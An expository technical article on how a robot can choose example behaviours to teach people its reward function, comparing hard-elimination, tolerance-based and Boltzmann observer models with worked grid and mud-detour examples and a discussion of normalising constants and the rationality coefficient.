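# Boltzmann observer models for choosing examples that teach a robot's reward

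## Teaching a robot's reward by example

A Boltzmann observer model describes mathematically how a person might infer what a robot values by watching it act. The name comes from physics, where Boltzmann's formula makes high-energy states exponentially rarer than low-energy ones. In the observer model, a person finds an explanation of the robot's behaviour exponentially less believable the worse that behaviour would be if the explanation were true. A robot choosing which of its behaviours to show a newcomer needs a model like this to predict what the newcomer will conclude from each one. Rival models can lead the robot to show different behaviours.

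People need to learn a robot's reward because they have to predict its behaviour in situations where they have never seen it act. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have already worked in private homes, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026), which lists predictable behaviour among the conditions for trusting a robot. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes an engineer who must certify a delivery robot for terrain it has not yet encountered, and a new owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much clutter it will tolerate before it avoids a corner. The standard example, from *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), is a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly before a turn and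 brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle. Passengers who know that the car puts safety far above speed expect the braking, but others are frightened by it.

Passengers would eventually learn how a self-driving car behaves by riding in it, but Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, estimates that this would take hours or even days, because they learn only from whatever traffic happens to turn up. Listing every situation in advance works in a factory but not on a public road. Giving people the robot's numerical reward is not much better. Lee and colleagues doubt that people can derive the best behaviour from it, particularly if it has many terms or a term as vague as aggressiveness, and Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, cites earlier work in which people found raw rewards and costs overwhelming. The remaining option is to show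 people examples of the robot's behaviour.

The choice of examples matters because most behaviour reveals little about the robot's reward. On an empty motorway, a reckless car and a timid one both hold their lane at the speed limit. Huang simulated 21,216 highway scenes, each with one other vehicle, and in 14,144 of them (two thirds) the self-driving car reaches its goal without having to deal with that vehicle. In a simpler example from the same thesis, a robot on a grid earns 10 for reaching a dark blue square and 1 for a light blue one, and loses 10 for crossing grey. If it starts beside the dark blue square, it steps onto it, and a watcher learns nothing about grey. If the same robot starts beside the light blue square, it goes around the grey squares to the dark blue one, so a watcher can tell both which goal it prefers and that it avoids grey.

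### Reward as a weighted sum

A robot's reward is the quantity it acts to maximise. The usual way to write it starts from a list of features, the measurable aspects of behaviour that could matter in the task. For a trajectory ξ, meaning the whole course of states and actions from start to finish, φ(ξ) collects the total of each feature along the way. The reward weights θ state how much each total counts:

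reward of ξ = θ · φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Huang and colleagues give their simulated car five features: closeness to the other vehicle, squared acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The car's true weights, written θ*, are −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5 in that order, so each feature lowers the reward. They rescale every feature except closeness to run from 0 to 1, so the −64 is not directly comparable to the other weights. They describe the resulting driver as not overly cautious about other cars, despite the large weight on closeness.

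An environment E fixes everything outside the robot's control. In driving, this means the lanes, the other vehicle's movements and the robot's starting position. Given E and weights θ, the optimal trajectory is the one with the highest reward among those possible in E. From here on, an example is an environment together with the robot's optimal trajectory in it under θ*.

Behaviour can reveal only the ratios between weights, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves the same trajectory optimal. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at one, which also rules out the degenerate reward in which every weight is zero and all behaviour is optimal.

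### From examples to beliefs

Methods for inferring a reward from behaviour come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and searches for the reward that would explain what the person did. When a robot teaches its reward, the person does the inferring. Dragan (2017) notes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that people interacting with a robot do not know its reward either and must infer it, and that the robot's actions influence whether they infer correctly.

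Start with the candidate rewards, the settings of θ that the observer is prepared to consider. The observer spreads some initial belief over them, the prior P(θ). Huang's simulations draw 1,000 candidates at random and give each the same prior. Lee and colleagues grant their observers a head start, on the guess that people already expect a robot to prefer fewer actions to more. Each example then shifts the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies a candidate's current standing by how well it accounts for what the robot just did:

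P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that the beliefs over all candidates add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because, given θ and the environment, earlier examples don't change how probable a trajectory is. The order of the examples therefore doesn't affect the final belief, though it may for real learners. The same updating can run on a sample of rewards. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) represents the robot's model of the person as a set of particles, each standing for one reward the person might have in mind.

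The robot knows θ*, so it can predict what such an observer would believe after any set of examples. It chooses the environments E₁, …, Eₙ that make P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) as large as possible. Huang's thesis derives this objective from a more general idea. An observer with perfect understanding would assign probability 1 to θ*. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the distance from the observer's belief to that ideal is −log P(θ*). If each example is scored by how much it reduces this distance, the intermediate beliefs cancel when the scores are added over a lesson. The total depends only on the observer's initial belief, which the robot cannot change, and the final belief, so maximizing the total means maximizing the final P(θ*).

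Searching every combination is impractical, since 21,216 environments make more than a trillion sets of three. Huang and colleagues have the robot choose greedily instead. It tries each environment, keeps the one that most raises the imagined observer's belief in θ*, updates that belief, and repeats. It stops at ten examples, or earlier if no other example helps.

This framework does not specify the likelihood P(ξ | θ), which is how probable the observer would find trajectory ξ if θ were the robot's reward. Choosing an observer model amounts to choosing this likelihood. Some models describe an observer who rules out candidate rewards entirely, while the Boltzmann model describes one who lowers their probability by degrees. Others describe an observer who compares how the robot's trajectory looks with the trajectory each candidate would have produced.

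### What all the views take for granted

However they fill in the likelihood, these models share three assumptions, and each can fail.

These models assume that the observer knows the features. Writing reward as a weighted sum loses no generality, as Huang and colleagues argue, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes, but the observer must then have the same complicated feature in mind. Lee and colleagues told the participants in their study which features counted and left them to infer only the weights. Huang and colleagues tested the assumption on simulated learners who overlooked either acceleration or turning. Teaching became much less effective, because in half of the environments chosen as examples, the car's trajectory was no longer the best one for a learner who had every other trade-off right. Learners who considered an extra feature did as well as before, though by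 a lenient standard that counted any candidate with the correct trade-offs among the shared features as a success.

They also assume that θ* is among the candidates. Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the candidates, so a true reward that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the robot shows. The learner who overlooks a feature has the same problem, because none of that learner's candidates fully matches the robot's reward.

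These observer models assume that the robot acts optimally. Huang states that teaching a reward works only for robots that optimise one perfectly, because their trade-offs have to be consistent across situations. For a robot that runs on an opaque learned policy, Huang proposes a different method, which shows people the few states where the choice of action matters most. The assumption also means that the robot can't change its behaviour in order to teach. A person teaching by demonstration may do so, and *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) treats a teacher's trajectories as acts of communication meant to signal a reward. In Huang's set-up, the robot picks the environment and then behaves in it as it always would. The observer reads the trajectory as ordinary behaviour, and the formula does not model any reasoning about why the robot picked that environment.

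The teaching models also make a broader assumption, that people explain robots by their rewards. Pagliarani and colleagues call the related assumption that observer and robot share a cost function "convenient but restrictive", partly because an observer need not mentally reproduce the robot's optimiser. The teaching models require something close to that reproduction for every candidate. A study by Narayan gives them some support. Narayan had 25 people explain in writing how they predicted a simulated robot's route, and two coders sorted the explanations. Fifteen people reasoned mainly from features, their costs and the trade-offs between them, while only two mainly copied what they had seen. The sample is small, the coders agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.63), and being asked to explain may have pushed people towards talking about costs. Still, the results make the broader assumption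 look reasonable, at least for simple grid tasks, though they don't show how finely people compare costs, which the likelihood depends on.

### Regret, and a robot that avoids mud

Suppose an observer entertains a candidate θ and sees the robot take some trajectory in E. The natural thing to ask is how much reward the robot would have given up by acting this way if θ were its real reward. Regret is the answer:

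regret of the shown trajectory under θ = θ · φ(best trajectory for θ in E) − θ · φ(shown trajectory)

Regret can never be negative, because no trajectory scores higher under θ than the best trajectory for θ. Zero regret means that the candidate θ explains the behaviour perfectly. Huang and colleagues call the same quantity reward-based distance. Narayan uses the same subtraction to score learners' predicted routes under the robot's true reward, whereas an observer model calculates regret under the candidate reward.

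In a simplified example adapted from Lee and colleagues, a delivery robot carries a package across a grid and loses 1 point per step and w points per patch of mud. The step penalty fixes the scale, so w is the only unknown. Its true value is 3, as in their version, and the observer starts by treating 0, 1, 2 and 3 as equally likely.

In example A, the robot can cross one patch of mud or take a detour that adds 2.5 steps. The half step prevents ties. In example B, the direct route crosses four patches and the detour adds 6 steps. The rest of the journey is the same on either route, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the mud penalty w is 3 steps per patch, the robot takes the detour in both examples, since 2.5 is less than 3 and 6 is less than 12.

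Now take an observer who suspects that w = 1. In A, a robot with that reward would have gone through the mud for a cost of 1, yet the observer sees it pay 2.5, so the regret is 1.5. In B it would have crossed four patches for 4 and instead pays 6, a regret of 2. The full set is:

| Candidate w | A: cost through the mud | A: regret of the 2.5-step detour | B: cost through the mud | B: regret of the 6-step detour |
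|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 (true) | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

To an observer who thinks mud is free, the robot's route wastes 6 steps in B and 2.5 in A, so B looks like stronger evidence against that belief. But B doesn't distinguish the true mud penalty, w = 3, from its closest rival, w = 2. With w = 2, the direct route would have a total penalty of 8, so the robot would still take the 6-step detour, and the detour has zero regret under both values. In A, the robot's route has a regret of half a step under w = 2. An observer who calculates exactly will notice that half step and know that w must be 3. One with only a rough sense of which routes are wasteful might well miss it, so a robot teaching that observer has reason to be cautious about relying on A.

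## The view that observers rule rewards out

An observer who calculates exactly can treat each example as a test that a candidate reward passes or fails. If the robot's trajectory is the best possible one under the candidate, the candidate stays. If any other trajectory would have earned more, even slightly more, the observer drops the candidate for good. This is hard elimination, and Huang and colleagues write it as a likelihood with only two values:

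P(ξ | θ) = 1 if θ · φ(ξ) ≥ θ · φ(ξ′) for every trajectory ξ′ possible in E, and 0 otherwise

An observer who starts with equal belief in every candidate reward ends with equal belief in those not ruled out. In the mud example, A alone is enough for this observer to identify w, while B leaves w = 2 and w = 3 with probability 1/2 each, so the robot would show A.

### Inequalities on the weights

Each comparison in that likelihood is a linear inequality on the weights, θ · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0. It is called a half-space constraint because the weights that satisfy it fill half of the space of possible θ, on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Example A implies that a patch of mud is as bad as at least 2.5 steps, and example B that it is as bad as at least 1.5. These bounds apply to every possible value of w, so the observer can use them without a list of four candidates.

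The weights that satisfy all of an example's inequalities form its behaviour equivalence class, the set of rewards under which the shown behaviour is optimal. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) works out this class for a grid of six cells, one of them grey, with the goal in the top left corner. The robot's best policy, its choice of action in every cell, goes around the grey cell, crossing three white cells instead. Each step into the future counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the three cells together count as 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539 white cells. The class therefore contains the rewards in which white cells have no positive reward and the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. A route from the top right cell is enough to determine the whole class, but a route from one of the other cells shows only that grey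 is no better than white.

On this view, the observer succeeds if it infers any reward in the policy's class, apart from one that is the same everywhere. It does not have to recover θ*, because Brown and Niekum prove that every such reward leads to behaviour that earns as much as the robot's own. The proof covers a single environment, however. In B, w = 2 and w = 3 both produce the detour, but in A they produce different routes. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that only another environment resolves. Their method, designed for teaching machines, therefore picks informative environments first and then the feedback within them. When they compared five items of each kind of feedback, demonstrations left a smaller set of possible rewards than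 pairwise comparisons, corrections or emergency stops, because one demonstration is taken to be better than many alternatives at once.

### Choosing examples by what survives

If the observer rules rewards out, the robot can judge an example by how much of the space of possible rewards remains. Lee and colleagues use weight vectors of length one, so the possible rewards in a task with three features lie on the surface of a sphere. Each inequality cuts the sphere through its centre and rules out the rewards on one side. The smaller the surface area left after all the cuts, the more informative the example.

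Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, built the first teaching algorithm of this kind. It samples random weight vectors, counts how many satisfy the inequalities from the demonstrations so far, and repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces the count most. To perform about as well as it did with the algorithm's demonstrations, a simulated learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting points on two of the four navigation tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

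Brown and Niekum found problems with counting random points. The method needs a threshold for when to stop, and a small remaining volume does not guarantee that the learner will behave well. Volume estimates also become unreliable when there are many features. Ties cause another problem. If the robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the inequalities run in both directions and become an equation. The surviving weights then lie on a flat sheet, which has no volume however large it is, so the algorithm stops even if there is more to teach.

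Their alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works on the inequalities directly:

1. Compute the robot's best policy and the inequalities that define its behaviour equivalence class.
2. Remove the redundant inequalities, which follow from the others.
3. Work out which of the remaining inequalities each possible demonstration would supply.
4. Add the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

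SCOT is named after the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Brown and Niekum compared it with the older volume method on 20 random grids with eight features. With ten million random points, the volume method took almost three hours and stopped too early, choosing only 8.45 state-action pairs on average. Its learner chose the wrong action in 18.6% of states. SCOT chose 17.16 pairs in about a second, and its learner chose the wrong action in 0.7% of states.

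SCOT has nothing to tune, because exact elimination has no equivalent of the rationality coefficient β. It also searches the whole continuous space of weights, so it doesn't need a list of candidates, which might leave out θ*. The method of Huang and colleagues needs such a list, and its computation grows with the list's length (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

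### Why greedy choice comes with a guarantee

Both algorithms pick one example at a time, and elimination limits how far the resulting lesson can fall short of the best one. Suppose a robot scores a lesson by the number of candidates it eliminates. Adding an example never brings a candidate back, so the score never falls. An example eliminates the same candidates whenever it is shown, but some may already be gone if it is shown later, so it never adds more to the score than it would have added earlier. A score with these diminishing returns is called submodular. For any non-decreasing submodular score that starts at zero, a classic result shows that greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible for a lesson of the same length. Cakmak and Lopes use this result for their volume measure, and Huang and colleagues use it to argue that greedy choice is near-optimal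 for an observer who eliminates candidates and starts with equal belief in each.

The guarantee covers the number of candidates eliminated, not the observer's belief in θ*, which can stay low. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the best ten examples would eliminate all 999 rivals, leaving the observer certain. Greedy choice is guaranteed to eliminate only 632 of them. If it eliminates no more than that, θ* is one of 368 survivors and has a probability of about 0.3%. Belief also doesn't have diminishing returns. With two rivals and two examples that each eliminate a different one, belief in θ* rises from 1/3 to 1/2 to 1, so the second example adds more than the first.

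Brown and Niekum claim the same 63% factor for SCOT, but SCOT searches for the shortest complete lesson, not the best lesson of a given length. The standard guarantee for a greedy search for the shortest lesson is that it uses at most a logarithmic factor more examples than necessary. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives such a bound for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring rewards. Finding the shortest lesson for that learner is computationally hard, but the greedy lesson is at most log(|A| − 1) times as long as the shortest, where |A| is the number of available actions.

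Ruling rewards out also gives an observer no reason to prefer one remaining reward over another. Brown and Niekum built a learner that can prefer one, because it considers whether a good teacher with a given reward would have chosen these examples. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from SCOT's examples than a learner that didn't consider how the teacher chose them.

### A tolerance for near misses

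Exact elimination assumes that people can tell the best trajectory from one that is nearly as good. Huang and colleagues doubt this and offer a version with a tolerance τ, in which the observer eliminates only the candidate rewards under which the robot's regret exceeds τ. Setting τ = 0 gives exact elimination.

A candidate now survives if θ · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ −τ for every alternative ξ′, so each boundary stays flat but moves away from the origin. The scale of the weights now matters, because multiplying a candidate by ten multiplies its regret by ten and may push it above τ. The robot's designer therefore has to fix a scale for τ to be meaningful. The submodularity argument still holds, because each example still eliminates a fixed set of candidates.

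Tolerance can reverse the choice between A and B. At τ = 0.5, both examples leave w = 2 and w = 3, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. At τ = 1.5, A eliminates only w = 0, while B eliminates w = 0 and w = 1, so the robot should show B. When τ is 6 or more, neither example eliminates anything. Huang and colleagues describe the same pattern in general. If τ is too large, observers learn nothing from most environments, and if it is too small, the model predicts that they have nothing left to learn after one or two examples. Huang and colleagues chose a value in between, reasoning that people are teachable but inexact.

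### Rivals that lose by a hair

Adding a tolerance τ gives up the exact version's advantage of having nothing to tune, and the cutoff is still sharp. At τ = 1.5, the observer doesn't penalize a rival reward with a regret of 1.5 at all but rules out one with a regret of 1.6. The exact version has its cutoff at zero, so it rules out a rival with any positive regret, however small.

This matters for teaching because close choices rule out more rewards under exact elimination. A 2.5-step detour shows that a patch of mud is at least as bad as 2.5 extra steps. A 2.9-step detour would show that it is at least as bad as 2.9, so it is the better example for this observer, even though taking it saves the robot only a tenth of a step. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm selected similarly close demonstrations, which start at the midpoint between two routes of similar reward or, where one terrain has a higher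 penalty, at the point where the longer route is only just better. Lee and colleagues write that SCOT's examples "delicately straddle decision-making boundaries".

An exact learner gets the most from such examples, but people rarely choose them without guidance. Cakmak and Lopes asked 40 people to choose demonstrations for a simulated robot, and five chose an optimal set. They told another 40 to start where the alternative routes were also good, and 17 of those chose an optimal set. The examples depend on comparing the routes, which the simulated robot could do exactly but a human learner may not be able to do.

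### Easier examples and likelier alternatives

Lee and colleagues accept much of this objection but keep the inequalities. In their 2021 paper, they suggest that a small area means both more information and more effort for the learner. Their algorithm therefore builds up to the hard examples. It first finds SCOT's examples, then sorts all the remaining possible demonstrations (25,600 in their mud-and-delivery task) into six clusters by area. It draws from alternate clusters, favors scenes with little clutter that resemble the previous one, and presents the examples from largest area to smallest. In their user study, the order made little difference overall, which they took as a sign that area alone is a poor measure of what people find informative.

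One reason may be the alternatives that SCOT uses. It considers a robot that takes one different action and then returns to its best policy, rather than whole rival routes. These comparisons are enough for an exact learner who sees the whole policy, but a person watching a robot rarely thinks this way. Lee and colleagues (2022) show that some of these alternatives don't make sense under any reward, such as a route that avoids the mud at first and drives through it later. Counting them overstates what a person learns, and leaving out the route the person expected understates it. In *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Melo and Lopes (2021) object that inequalities of this kind require a learner who already knows the robot's policy or can at least sample from it. Their learner instead assumes that each shown action beats the others by at least some margin ε, the reverse of a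 tolerance.

The 2022 method draws its alternatives from what the learner currently believes. Suppose a learner has seen the robot take a two-step detour around mud and concludes that mud carries a penalty of unknown size. That learner may well expect a four-step detour too. If the penalty is equivalent to only three steps, the robot drives straight through the mud, and this unexpected route sets an upper limit on the penalty. The algorithm samples rewards that the learner might still hold and computes the route each would produce in every environment. It then shows the example that shrinks the remaining area of possible rewards by the largest factor, updates the learner's beliefs, and samples again. Lee and colleagues also tried introducing features gradually, first mud against steps, then recharging against steps, then all three together. In their user study, examples from the belief-based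 method helped people on hard tests and hurt them on easy ones.

These changes affect which examples the robot shows and which alternatives it considers, but the imagined learner still eliminates a reward however small the margin. And if a person misreads one example and rules out θ*, no later example can restore it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, from the same group, addresses this problem by giving all rewards that satisfy an inequality the same weight and lowering the weight of those that violate it exponentially with their distance from the boundary. Narayan uses the same rule. The distance is an angle between weight vectors, not an amount of reward, so a rival's weight can fall by the same amount whether the robot's choice is worse under that rival by half a step's worth of reward or by fifty steps' worth.

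## The view that observers weigh rewards by near-optimality

A Boltzmann observer never rules a reward out. Each example instead lowers belief in a candidate by an amount that depends on the regret of the robot's trajectory under it:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−β × regret of ξ under θ)

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly regret lowers a reward's weight, and 1/β is the temperature. In mud example A, the robot's detour has a regret of half a step under w = 2 and 2.5 steps under w = 0. At β = 1, w = 2 keeps 61% as much weight as w = 3, and w = 0 keeps 8%. The true reward's weight never reaches zero, so if an observer misreads one example, later examples can raise it again. The weights also depend on the size of the loss, unlike under a rule based on angles between weight vectors.

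The sign ∝ leaves out a constant. Researchers using this model have treated it in different ways, and the choice changes what the observer concludes.

### From noisy choice to watching a robot

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the model back to Luce's axiom of choice, from mathematical psychology. The axiom implies that a person chooses an option with probability equal to its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, the result is the Luce–Shepard rule, in which option o has probability exp(βR(o)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. Only differences in reward matter under this rule. At β = 1, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option worth 2 as one worth 1, and the same ratio holds for options worth 102 and 101.

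Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of rule to let a machine infer an expert's reward from the expert's actions. Their expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter α, which corresponds to β, represents the machine's confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions, and they call the formula a Boltzmann-type distribution with temperature 1/α. Because several rewards usually explain the same behaviour, their method returns a probability distribution over rewards. They also show that an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which returns a single reward, finds the most probable reward in their model when the expert is optimal, the machine knows the expert's whole policy, and the prior favours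 rewards near zero.

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the exponential from another direction. Suppose one knows only the average feature totals of some demonstrated trajectories, such as the average distance and the average number of turns. Many probability distributions over trajectories have those averages. The maximum-entropy principle selects the most spread-out one, which *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as matching the feature counts without assuming anything more about the behaviour. To find it, one maximizes the entropy −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) with a multiplier θₖ for each feature average and another that makes the probabilities add up to one. When the derivative is zero, log P(ξ) equals θ · φ(ξ) plus a term that is the same for every trajectory, so

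P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · φ(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′

Z(θ) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward weights appear as multipliers. There is no separate β, so the weight vector is longer for a demonstrator who almost always takes the best route than for an erratic one.

Both of these methods were for machines that watch people, while cognitive scientists used similar mathematics to describe people who watch other agents. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) models observers in a simple animated world who infer an agent's goal and then predict what it will do when its surroundings change. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) bases the account on a principle of rationality: people expect an agent to plan approximately rationally towards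 its goals, given its beliefs about the world.

Huang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2017, in a setting where a person watches a robot that deliberately chooses its examples. Huang points out that the Bayesian account of human reasoning had proved accurate for tasks where people infer a goal. Passengers in a self-driving car usually know the destination and need to learn how the car trades safety against speed. That is a finer judgement, so applying the Boltzmann formula to it is an extrapolation.

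### What the noise is about

The coefficient β can describe either the demonstrator or the observer. If it describes the demonstrator, the robot usually takes the best trajectory but sometimes takes a slightly worse one, and β measures how reliable it is. Ramachandran and Amir had this meaning in mind, and they tested their method on two simulated experts that fell short of optimal, one because its learning stopped early and the other because it planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ziebart and colleagues likewise developed their model for navigation and driving data that they call inherently noisy and imperfect.

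The other possibility is that the demonstrator is optimal but the observer can't judge small differences in reward. Huang and colleagues interpret the model this way. Their robot always takes its best trajectory, and their observer has difficulty comparing the total rewards of two trajectories. β then measures how precisely a person judges, so a robot can't raise it by driving better.

Huang and colleagues write that the two sources of noise lead to the same model. The formulas can coincide, but the two interpretations have different implications for repeated examples. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of successive examples, so showing example A ten times has the same effect as showing it once with β ten times as large. The weight of w = 2, relative to w = 3, falls from 0.61 to 0.007. If the robot errs at random, the observer is right to discount w = 2 this much, because a robot that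 slightly preferred the mud would probably have driven through it at least once in ten trips. If the robot is reliable and the observer is imprecise, the observer learns nothing new from the tenth showing. An observer who can't tell a cost of 2 from a cost of 2.5 the first time will probably make the same mistake again, but multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the mistakes are independent.

The interpretations also imply different predictions about what the robot will do on a new stretch of mud. An observer who thinks the robot errs expects its behavior to vary, while one who trusts the robot but doubts their own arithmetic expects it to do the same thing every time and is unsure only what that will be.

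### The constant that changes with the candidate

Start from the full Boltzmann probability of a trajectory, with β written out:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ · φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ · φ(ξ′))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(β × the best reward available under θ) doesn't change the fraction. The top becomes exp(−β × regret of ξ under θ). The bottom becomes a sum of the same expression over all trajectories, which can be written N(θ). Taking logarithms gives

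log P(ξ | θ) = −β × regret of ξ under θ − log N(θ)

N(θ) is an effective number of near-optimal trajectories. The best trajectory under θ adds 1 to it, a trajectory with a regret of 1/β adds about 0.37, and one with a much larger regret adds almost nothing. N(θ) is therefore close to 1 when one trajectory is clearly best under θ, and close to 50 when fifty trajectories are nearly tied for best and the rest are much worse.

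The regret form of the likelihood leaves out N(θ), which the normalised form keeps. Huang and colleagues present their regret form as equivalent to the maximum-entropy distribution. Their derivation drops Z(θ) and then multiplies by exp(−β × the best reward under θ). Neither factor depends on the trajectory, so the derivation is correct for comparing trajectories under a fixed θ. But an observer learning a reward compares values of θ after seeing one trajectory. Both factors depend on θ, so for that observer the two forms differ by the factor N(θ).

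Here are both forms for the 2.5-step detour in example A, at β = 1. The table adds the candidate w = 5, which the earlier version of the example didn't include.

| Candidate w | Regret of the detour | Regret form | N(θ) | Normalised form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.38 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

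The likelihood must account for what else the robot could have done. If it were exp(β × reward) alone, the observer would learn nothing from A, because the detour touches no mud and has a penalty of 2.5 under every w. In Huang's grid example, the robot likewise walks around the grey squares, so its reward is the same whether the penalty for grey is 10 or 0. Huang reports that the belief still concentrates on the true reward, which is possible only if the likelihood accounts for the shortcut the robot did not take.

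Ramachandran and Amir drop the normalising constant. They fold it into a single factor that they treat as the same for every reward, and their proof that the sampling algorithm runs quickly ignores it. Adding the same amount c to every state's reward raises every Q* by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step, but doesn't change the best behaviour. Without the constant, the likelihood of the raised reward is higher by a factor of exp(αc/(1 − γ)) for every action the machine observes, so the method favours rewards that are high everywhere. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the best available reward, which cancels any bonus that every trajectory collects.

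### When a stronger preference beats the true one

The last two rows of the table have the same regret but different normalised likelihoods. If the mud penalty is 5, the detour improves the robot's reward by 2.5, and a Boltzmann robot takes it 92% of the time. If the penalty is 3, the detour improves the reward by 0.5, and the robot takes it 62% of the time. An observer who uses the normalised form and sees the detour therefore considers w = 5 more probable than the true value.

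This inference is sound for a robot that sometimes errs, since such a robot takes the detour more often if it hates mud, but not for one that never errs, which would take the detour every time with either weight. Showing A more often makes the mistake worse, because each showing multiplies the odds in favour of w = 5 by 1.48. After ten showings, the observer considers it 52 times as probable as w = 3. An example in which the two rewards lead to different behaviour corrects the belief. Suppose the next detour is 4 steps long. The robot now drives through the mud, which has a probability of 0.73 under w = 3 and 0.27 under w = 5. After one showing of each example, the observer assigns a probability of 0.46 to the true value, w = 3, and 0.25 to w = 5.

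The constant sometimes favours the true reward. Under the true reward, the shown trajectory beats the best alternative by a margin of half a step in A and six steps in B. The detour in B has no regret under either w = 2 or w = 3, so the regret form can't separate them. The normalised form gives 0.998 to w = 3 and 0.88 to w = 2, because the detour has a larger margin under w = 3, which is the true reward. How these margins affect the robot's choice of examples depends on the temperature.

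Huang and colleagues used the regret form in their driving experiments and mention in a footnote that normalising it gave very similar results. This is plausible for driving, though they report no figures and the remark covers only that domain. In the scene that their exact model picked as its one example, every candidate's best trajectory differed at least slightly from the others, so other candidates rarely tie with the true reward as w = 5 does in the mud. A high β would also hide the effect of normalising. At β = 10, the advantage of w = 5 over w = 3 in example A shrinks from 48% to less than 1%, because N(θ) is close to 1 for any candidate with a clear favourite.

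The two forms still differ at very low β, although the difference is easy to miss because no single example changes the observer's beliefs much. The logarithm of the normalised likelihood is then roughly β times the gap between the shown trajectory's reward and the average reward over all trajectories, plus a term that is the same for every candidate reward. The regret form instead compares the shown trajectory with the best one. An observer with a low β who sees many examples could therefore end up with different beliefs under the two forms.

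*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) keeps the normalising constant by design. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a household task and infers a short program describing what the person intended. The likelihood is a Boltzmann distribution at two levels, the choice of strategy and its execution, and each candidate program has its own constant. The scoring also favours programs specific enough to make the demonstration likely compared with plausible alternatives, because otherwise a program that permits anything would explain every demonstration. The robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planners without this inference after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. That comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the constant contributed.

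### The length of the weight vector

In both forms, β and θ appear only as a product, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight in every candidate. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the scale of the candidates is fixed. If their scales differ, each candidate in effect has its own β.

Without a fixed scale, the regret form favours small rewards too much. Under the all-zero reward, every trajectory is equally good, so the regret is always zero and the likelihood is always 1. No set of examples can therefore make the observer prefer the true reward to the all-zero one. Candidates close to zero are almost as hard to rule out. Under a candidate with no penalty for mud and a penalty of 1 per step, the detour in A has a likelihood of 0.08. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the regret is 0.25 and the likelihood is 0.78, although both candidates would produce the same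 behaviour everywhere.

The normalised form handles the all-zero reward easily. It gives that candidate a likelihood of 1 divided by the number of trajectories, which is 1/2 in A, so after ten such examples the product is below one in a thousand. Its weakness is that it favours large rewards. Doubling all the true weights in A raises the own margin from half a step to one and the likelihood from 0.62 to 0.73, and further increases bring the likelihood arbitrarily close to 1. If a demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the best trajectory is always unique, a maximum-entropy fit therefore never converges, because scaling up the true weights always improves the fit.

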